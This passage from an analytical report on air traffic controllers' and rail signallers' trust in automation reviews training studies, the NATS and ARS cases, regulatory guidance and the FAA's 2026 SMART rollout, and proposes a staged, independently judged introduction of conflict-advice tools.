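The studies described so far lasted a few hours at most, but researchers at California State University, Long Beach, followed students through a 16-week course in radar control. The students learned on a simulator with tools planned for NextGen, the FAA's programme to modernise air traffic control.

Two of the university's studies tried to teach trust directly. *Training Air Traffic Controller Trust in Automation within a NextGen Environment* (Higham, Vu and colleagues, 2013) examined performance after a course in trusting automated tools. According to the laboratory's summary of its trust research, people reported less workload but less situation awareness in scenarios where every aircraft was compatible with the tools. Because that result compares kinds of traffic, it is better evidence about working with the tools than about the effect of the trust training.

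*Training student air traffic controllers to trust automation* (Miramontes et al., 2015) found that students trained to trust automation managed traffic more efficiently early on. Students with greater emotional stability also reported more trust, which fits the evidence that disposition influences trust in the early stages.

The aim of this training is open to question, because teaching people to trust a tool helps only if they trust it too little. Masalonis's warning and the FAA's extra slides seem better models because they taught people when to trust the tool.

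#### What Mirchi and colleagues found

In *Air traffic controller trust in automation in NextGen*, Mirchi and colleagues (2015) compared several trust questionnaires and examined how students' scores related to their behaviour. Mirchi describes the results in The Conversation. Students answered questions about their trust in the automated tools on the first day, at the midterm exam in week nine and at the final exam.

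The students' trust rose over the 16-week course, though by different amounts. The scale for trust in the whole air traffic management system was particularly sensitive to this rise, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of trust in the tools. The students were also learning to use the simulator, talk to pilots and solve conflicts. Someone who is doing well may rate the whole system more highly, even if their opinion of the conflict detector hasn't changed.

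At the final exam, some of the more trusting students were less aware of the situation in heavy traffic. Mirchi suggests they may have become complacent and made less effort to keep their own picture of the airspace. More trusting students were also less likely to override the automation. For example, they were less likely to move aircraft they thought were too close together but that the conflict detector classified as far enough apart.

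Mirchi considers this appropriate reliance, which it was if the detector was right and the students knew what it covered. *The Effects of Early Training with Automation Tools* (Battiste, Choi and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation from the same laboratory in which the detector gave alerts only when both aircraft had NextGen equipment. A student who assumed that any other pair was safe because there was no alert would have been relying on a check that the software never made.

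#### What a correlation among a few students can show

The link between trust and awareness is a correlation, and the groups of students were probably small. The two semesters that Battiste and colleagues studied had 10 and 14 students. With 14 students, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.81, and a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would detect it less than one time in five, and would overestimate it whenever they did.

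A correlation also doesn't show what caused what. Trusting the tools may have made students less attentive. Or weaker students, who struggled to keep track of the traffic, may have leaned on the tools and come to value them more, which alone could produce high trust scores and low awareness scores.

The link appeared only at the final exam. Mirchi takes this to mean that trust and its effects changed as students got to know the technology. That may be so, but comparing several scales with several kinds of behaviour on three occasions will probably produce some correlations by chance.

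By contrast, Kunii (2006), in *Student Pilot Situational Awareness*, found that the student pilots who trusted technology the most had the best situation awareness. Flying is a different task from controlling traffic, but the result is a reason not to assume that trust generally makes people less attentive. Researchers could test whether it does so in controllers by giving only some trainees reasons to trust a tool more, then comparing how well both groups follow the traffic.

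#### Voice or data link

Students' use of a tool can also change for reasons other than trust. Battiste and colleagues studied whether students who started with data link would keep preferring it to the radio. For the first eight weeks, 75% of one group's aircraft had data link. For the other group, the share was 25% in the study's first semester and zero in the second. Both groups then trained with data link. At the midterm and final exams, half the aircraft had it.

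The students with little early exposure gave 56% of their altitude clearances by voice at the midterm and 55% at the final. For those with a lot of early exposure, the share rose from 42% to 59%. Battiste and colleagues conclude that students came to prefer voice regardless of their early exposure.

The students' preference for voice over data link seems to have been a sensible choice rather than a sign of distrust. Data link required them to work through menus and did not give them the pilot's immediate reply. Students who gave more of their heading changes by voice also handed aircraft over to the next sector sooner. The students who had mastered the basic skills by the midterm used voice more than the others did, so the preference does not seem to reflect a failure to learn the new technology.

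The preference was weak, though. Students apparently used voice for aircraft without data link and data link for the rest, so the share of clearances they gave by voice depended partly on which aircraft they chose to move. Half the aircraft had data link, so a student with no preference would have given about 50% of clearances by voice.

Early training may have more lasting effects on how well students work. Battiste and colleagues cite a study by Vu and colleagues in which practising with both kinds of aircraft from the start helped weaker students, but not stronger ones, manage traffic more efficiently.

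### Does experience with one tool change general trust?

We have very little evidence on whether using one tool changes general trust in automation, mainly because researchers rarely measure general trust twice. Woroch and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire on attitudes towards automation, but only before the experiment, to check that the two groups were alike. Repeating it at the end would have shown whether two hours with a tool that was often wrong had affected those attitudes. Even then, any effect might not have lasted until the next day.

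Mirchi's study comes closer, since students' trust in the whole air traffic management system rose over four months. But they used several tools during that time, and the scale did not measure their trust in automation in general.

In the experiment where 40 people learned an air traffic control program, working with automation made them less willing to accept higher levels of it. This change in acceptance went in the opposite direction to the change in Mirchi's students. Both results can be true, because people may come to trust the tools they have while becoming more cautious about giving software further control.

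How much one tool could affect general trust depends on what people average. The earlier example gave each of ten tools equal weight. Suppose instead that the controller averages individual results and sees 1,000 in a week. If 980 come from familiar systems that are right 99% of the time and 20 come from a new tool that is right half the time, about 98% of all the results are still right. If trust followed that average, a very bad tool would barely change general trust, unless one of its failures was alarming enough to outweigh hundreds of routine successes.

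Trainees would be the best people to study, because their views of professional automation are still forming. A course like the one at Long Beach already tests students three times. Researchers could add a questionnaire on general trust to each test and give some students a less reliable conflict detector than others, which would directly test whether a tool's reliability affects general trust.

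## Designing and introducing new support tools

A survey in which controllers say they like automation is weak evidence that they will trust a conflict adviser their centre is about to install. If, for illustration, the correlation between general trust and trust in the new tool were 0.3, about 40% of the controllers with above-average general trust would have below-average trust in the tool. Every controller might also distrust the tool, with those who have high general trust distrusting it only slightly less.

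Managers therefore need to assess trust in each new tool separately, and again after any update that changes how the tool behaves. When trust is low, they also need to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | What controllers might say | What could help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | It goes off all day for nothing | Better data, or filters for known harmless cases | Encouraging controllers to trust it |
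| Poor fit with working methods | The advice is safe, but nobody here works like that | Changing the advice or the interface | More accurate predictions |
| Opacity | I can't tell why it chose that aircraft | Showing the prediction and the reason for the choice | An overall accuracy figure |
| Loss of authority | It's my decision, however good the advice is | Leaving the decision with the controller and settling who is liable | A fuller explanation |
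| Unfamiliarity | I don't know when I'm supposed to use it | Practice on realistic traffic, including cases where the tool fails | A redesign |

The West African conflict alert is a clear case of the first cause. Most of its false alerts came from a failure to match two position reports for the same aircraft, a problem for engineers to fix. Training controllers to take the alert more seriously would have taught them to trust alerts that were wrong 99% of the time.

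Other cases are harder to diagnose. Controllers who ignored URET's planning functions may not have known when to use them, or the functions may not have suited the way the radar controller and the planner divided the work. A manager could test this fairly easily by teaching one crew to plan with the tool and checking a month later whether they were using the functions. If the crew still ignored them, unfamiliarity would probably not be the main cause.

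Some remedies also have drawbacks. Software that requires stronger evidence before it gives an alert will miss more conflicts, and a fuller explanation can make controllers notice that they disagree with the advice.

### Time Based Separation at NATS

Controllers have traditionally kept landing aircraft a set distance apart, largely to protect each one from the turbulence behind the aircraft ahead. In a strong headwind, aircraft take longer to cover that distance, so fewer can land. At 150 knots over the ground, for example, an aircraft covers a gap of five nautical miles in two minutes, which allows 30 landings an hour. If the wind cuts the speed to 120 knots, the same gap takes two and a half minutes and the rate falls to 24 landings an hour.

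Time Based Separation, which NATS introduced at Heathrow in 2015, keeps the time constant instead. In the example, two minutes at 120 knots is four nautical miles. The software calculates the distance for each pair of aircraft and marks it on the controller's display. Controllers need to trust the tool a good deal, because they can't easily check the calculation by eye and the gap may be smaller than the one they learned to treat as the minimum.

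In *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, Pybus (2022) explored how controllers felt about the change. He interviewed controllers who had to use the system, asked them to sort cards with words describing how they felt about its effect on their role, and invited their comments on his analysis. He also talked to senior managers.

Pybus describes a system that challenged controllers' ideas of how to provide a safe service, and he emphasises the emotional side of the change. He found possible links between the controllers' accounts and established models of how people accept technology and organisational change. One of these models, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, attributes use to four main influences: expected benefit, ease of use, other people's opinions, and practical support. Trust in the tool is not one of the four, so improving all of them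 might lead controllers to use a tool they still doubted.

He also sees a separate need for trust between the people who advocate a new system and those who have to use it. That seems right, because a controller who thinks the project team hid a problem last time has reason to doubt the team's accuracy figures for the new system.

Pybus was a manager at NATS, which sponsored the research. Controllers may have held back some criticism from a manager, though his position also gave him access that an outsider might not have had. Because the controllers had to use the system, their use of it isn't evidence that they trusted it. Interviews of this kind can show how controllers experienced a change, but they can't establish which influence made them accept it.

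### Rail signallers and the importance of understanding

Some of the best evidence on professionals' trust in a tool they have used for years comes from the railways. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British signallers who work with Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets routes for trains from the timetable and selects which late train goes first. Signallers monitor it and can set a route before it does, block it on one stretch of track, or switch it off.

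The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. For 90 minutes, an observer noted every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS.

Despite their long experience, their overall trust was neutral. They agreed that ARS performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. All but one used it, although three strongly disagreed that they trusted it.

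Signallers spent between 1% and 19% of the time intervening. Those who intervened least, compared with others at the same workstation, reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. They did not differ from the signallers who intervened most on any of the three statements about its competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems.

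The statistics only weakly support that ranking. The researchers compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. The two groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on whether they understood how ARS worked and by about 1.4 on whether they could rely on it to function as it should, so the two gaps were nearly equal. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour. Nine of these 57 comparisons were significant, and about three would be expected to be significant by chance.

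The result for competence also has an explanation. If all the signallers agree that ARS works well in normal conditions, their answers can't distinguish those who intervene often from those who don't, even if competence matters a lot to them.

The signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, even though it does not indicate which route it will set next. They may have been expressing a good opinion of ARS more than describing it, and some of their claims to understand it could also reflect that opinion. Nobody tested whether they could predict what it would do.

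This may apply only partly to air traffic control. Like signallers, controllers are highly trained, work for years with the same software, and can usually act before it does. But a train can stop and wait, and separate equipment prevents signallers and ARS from setting conflicting routes, so a poor decision by ARS mostly causes delay. Controllers have less room to learn about a tool by letting it make mistakes. Some of their tools are also less reliable than ARS. Once a tool works well, differences in trust may depend on how well users understand it, but better understanding would not have made controllers trust the West African alert.

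The study is more useful to air traffic control for its method. Researchers could use the same method to observe controllers with a new tool, but replace the statements about understanding with a short test in which controllers predict what the tool would do in ten recorded situations. A controller who claims to understand the tool but predicts only four correctly needs more training, regardless of how much they trust it.

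### Official guidance and the evidence for it

In 2003, EUROCONTROL issued three volumes of SHAPE guidelines on trust, covering the literature, measurement, and principles. Most of the tools they addressed gave warnings or tested plans, and machine learning did not reach the control room until much later. The guidelines' most durable advice is to rate trust in each tool separately.

Newer guidance is mostly about AI and covers much more than trust. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sorted applications into those that assist people, those that work in a team with them, and those that are more autonomous. Its requirements increase as the software gains authority. EASA also asks for explanations that suit the person who will use them. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which is mainly about aircraft, the FAA recommends an incremental approach.

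In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, also applies. According to a letter from lawmakers to the FAA (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", so agencies must test it before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators sufficiently.

The table compares the main recommendations with the experiments described earlier.

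| Recommendation | Who makes it | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Assess trust in each tool separately | EUROCONTROL | Indirect. One faulty aid often lowers trust in others, so a combined rating would not locate the fault |
| Train people before first use, including on the tool's weaknesses | European ATM Master Plan; the US memorandum asks for training in general | Fairly good. In two experiments, trust matched reliability better, but performance clearly improved in only one, under high workload |
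| Explain the tool's output in a way that suits the user | EASA | Mixed. More transparent displays had no overall effect on controllers' responses in MAHALO |
| Test the tool before deployment | US memorandum | Good. Controllers detected conflicts less well with imperfect aids in simulations |
| Introduce AI in increments | FAA | Little. NASA's controllers grew more confident as automation increased, but they were also getting more practice |
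| Involve controllers in design and testing | IFATCA and controllers' unions favour this | No direct test |

Controllers are worth involving in the design of a tool, even without experimental evidence that this increases trust. They know which aircraft will climb slowly and which warnings their colleagues will ignore, and it is cheaper to learn this before the software is finished. Researchers could test whether their involvement makes other controllers trust the tool by giving two centres the same tool and telling only one of them that controllers had helped to design it.

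### The FAA's SMART software

The FAA began using an AI-based planning system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre.

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems. The software combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace limits to predict where traffic will build up. It then recommends routes and departure times, ideally before the aircraft leave the gate. The FAA writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which seems to mean clashes between plans, such as too many flights due in one place at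 once, rather than two particular aircraft coming too close.

In Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026), Frank Matus of Thales, which competed for the contract, described SMART's aim as predicting conditions from six months to hours before a flight. A conflict adviser works minutes ahead, so SMART is closer to the traffic-flow tool in the FAA's training experiment than to the resolution advisories in MUFASA.

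#### Who uses it

The main users of the FAA's AI-supported air traffic tool are traffic managers, who balance demand across the airspace (Ryan, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, 2026). A team of FAA specialists in Washington checks the tool's recommendations before they go to control facilities, and people at each facility decide whether to accept them (BigGo Finance, *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers*, 2026).

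The person who accepts a recommendation may not be the one who has to handle the result. If a traffic manager reroutes 12 extra flights around a storm and through a quiet sector, that sector's controller has to handle them. In their letter, the lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic managers could override a recommendation after their facility's leadership had accepted it. An assessment of trust should therefore cover both groups. Traffic managers could reasonably trust SMART's routes because delays fall, while sector controllers distrust them because the routes keep sending them traffic at bad times.

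#### What the union and the maker say

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, strongly supported the government's modernisation programme and wanted controllers to be part of it (NATCA, 2025). But when its president, Nick Daniels, discussed SMART in 2026, he said the core of the job would stay with people. "Humans will separate airplanes," he said, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

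When the FAA launched its SMART AI system, the air traffic controllers' union said it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Lawmakers wrote that some frontline staff had heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

The union's positions do not show high general trust in automation alongside low trust in SMART, because its support for modernisation covers repairs to buildings as well as software, and its complaint is about consultation. It could hold both positions even if every traffic manager thought SMART's advice was excellent. No survey of the people who use SMART seems to have appeared.

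Air Space Intelligence and Thales said before the award that the project would not replace controllers in second-by-second safety decisions, according to POLITICO's *AI in the sky* (2026). That addresses controllers' fear of losing authority, but not whether the routes are good.

OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes how dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use the company's Flyways AI to compare options and choose a route. This experience is relevant, but a dispatcher chooses routes for one airline's flights, whereas the FAA has to fit every airline's flights into the same airspace. A route that dispatchers are right to trust might cause problems if 30 aircraft took it.

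#### Public anxiety is a different matter

Rose (2026) notes in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART arrived when the public was increasingly anxious about AI. Passengers' anxiety is a poor guide to whether traffic managers trust the software, because most passengers have never seen it work and many probably think it steers aircraft.

The lawmakers also worried that controllers would trust SMART too much. They cited research on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations too readily, and feared that overworked staff would be especially prone to it.

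Reassurance can also work on lawmakers without affecting the staff who use the tool. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Beyer, who had been sceptical about the launch in the Washington area, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries. A traffic manager in Atlanta would learn more from comparing a month of SMART's forecasts with the actual traffic than from such a conversation.

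#### From Washington to the whole country

The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 of the country's en-route centres. It called the first stage a success, saying that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

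That is 3.6 flights a day. The accepted routes appear to have been useful, but the figures don't show how many recommendations people rejected, whether they were right to reject them, or what happened in the sectors that received the extra traffic. The fifty days were in autumn, so they included little of the summer thunderstorm season and almost no winter weather, the conditions in which a planning tool would be needed most.

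The FAA has an argument for introducing SMART faster than it would a conflict adviser, because specialists check the recommendations, controllers still separate the aircraft, and there is usually time to undo a bad route. But two weeks after the announcement, House Democrats were still asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

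### A staged introduction

A centre needs to start more slowly with a tool that advises on conflicts. Suppose it wants to introduce one that suggests headings and levels. The numbers below are hypothetical, but they illustrate what the centre can learn from each stage.

In shadow use, the tool runs on live traffic while the controllers on duty can't see its advice. Other controllers review the advice later. Engineers also simulate what would have happened if someone had followed it, because the controller on duty will have solved the conflict another way.

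If the tool gives 40 pieces of advice a day, it will give 3,000 in 75 days. If none of them is unsafe, the centre can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe advice is below about one in 1,000. At 40 a day, that could mean an unsafe suggestion every 25 days. Controllers would have to catch these, and the centre can't learn from shadow use whether they would.

In a simulation with planted errors, thirty controllers each work through busy traffic in which two of the tool's suggestions are bad. The resulting 60 bad suggestions are enough to estimate, to within roughly ten percentage points, how often controllers accept bad advice. If one in 1,000 suggestions is bad in live traffic, the centre would need 60,000 suggestions to collect 60 bad ones, which would take about four years.

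During limited live use, one watch uses the tool in a few sectors, for aircraft in level flight, and sees advice only on request. Controllers issue every clearance themselves. The centre should not rely on volunteers, who probably like the tool more than their colleagues do. It should also add a busy sector before drawing conclusions, since controllers in the MUFASA project accepted more advice when traffic was heavy.

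The other watches start using the tool at intervals of a month or two, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Controllers continue to practise without the tool so that they can manage when it fails.

#### What to measure

At every stage, the trust ratings and usage logs can follow the design described earlier for isolating a real gap. Reviewers who don't know what the controller did also judge whether each suggestion was good.

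The overall acceptance rate is a bad measure of success. For example, two watches might each receive 1,000 suggestions, 950 good and 50 bad.

| | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First watch | 855 of 950 | 5 of 50 | 86% |
| Second watch | 815 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 86% |

The second watch accepted nine times as many bad suggestions. A manager who looked only at the last column would think both watches were doing equally well.

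#### When to stop or change the tool

The centre should write its criteria down before the first stage, because a project that has already cost millions creates pressure to find that things are going well. They might include the following:

- Suspend the tool if a controller accepts a suggestion that would bring two aircraft too close, and find out why both the software and the controller missed the problem.
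- Restrict the tool if its errors are concentrated in one kind of traffic, such as climbing aircraft.
- Change the training if controllers accept good and bad suggestions at similar rates.
- Change the advice or the display if controllers keep rejecting good suggestions for the same reason.
- Withdraw the tool if, after six months, controllers do just as well without it.

A fall in trust is not on the list because controllers ought to trust the tool less if it turns out to be worse than they expected. A rise in trust would be more worrying if the error rate had not improved.

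Someone other than the supplier or the project's manager should decide whether the tool has met the criteria. The lawmakers asked the FAA what would count as success for SMART, who would judge it, and whether anyone recorded which recommendations people accepted or overrode.

### When building trust becomes persuasion

Some people will object, with some justification, that attention to trust is a way of getting controllers to accept a decision managers have already made. Organisations that have bought a tool rarely spend money on making people more sceptical of it. Controllers who help design the tool may become advocates for it, and their colleagues may trust it because they trust the advocates. Pybus's advice on building relationships between advocates and users could work equally well in an honest project or a dishonest one.

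Persuasion can also make a sector less safe. If a skilful presentation convinces controllers that a mediocre conflict adviser is excellent, they will check it less often.

I think the usual aim of calibrated trust is correct, but any project team can claim to pursue it. A stricter test is whether the programme could count as a success if controllers ended up trusting the tool less. A campaign with a target of 90% acceptance would fail this test, though training that includes the tool's worst failures could pass it.

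Trainers can mislead controllers even with accurate information, for instance by quoting a detector's overall accuracy and leaving out its false alerts. Controllers' representatives should therefore have access to the full results and be able to add to the training material.

Controllers also need to be able to decline the tool without penalty during its trial period. Some will reject a good tool for bad reasons, which will delay its benefits. But if controllers cannot refuse, the centre loses one of its clearest signs that something is wrong.
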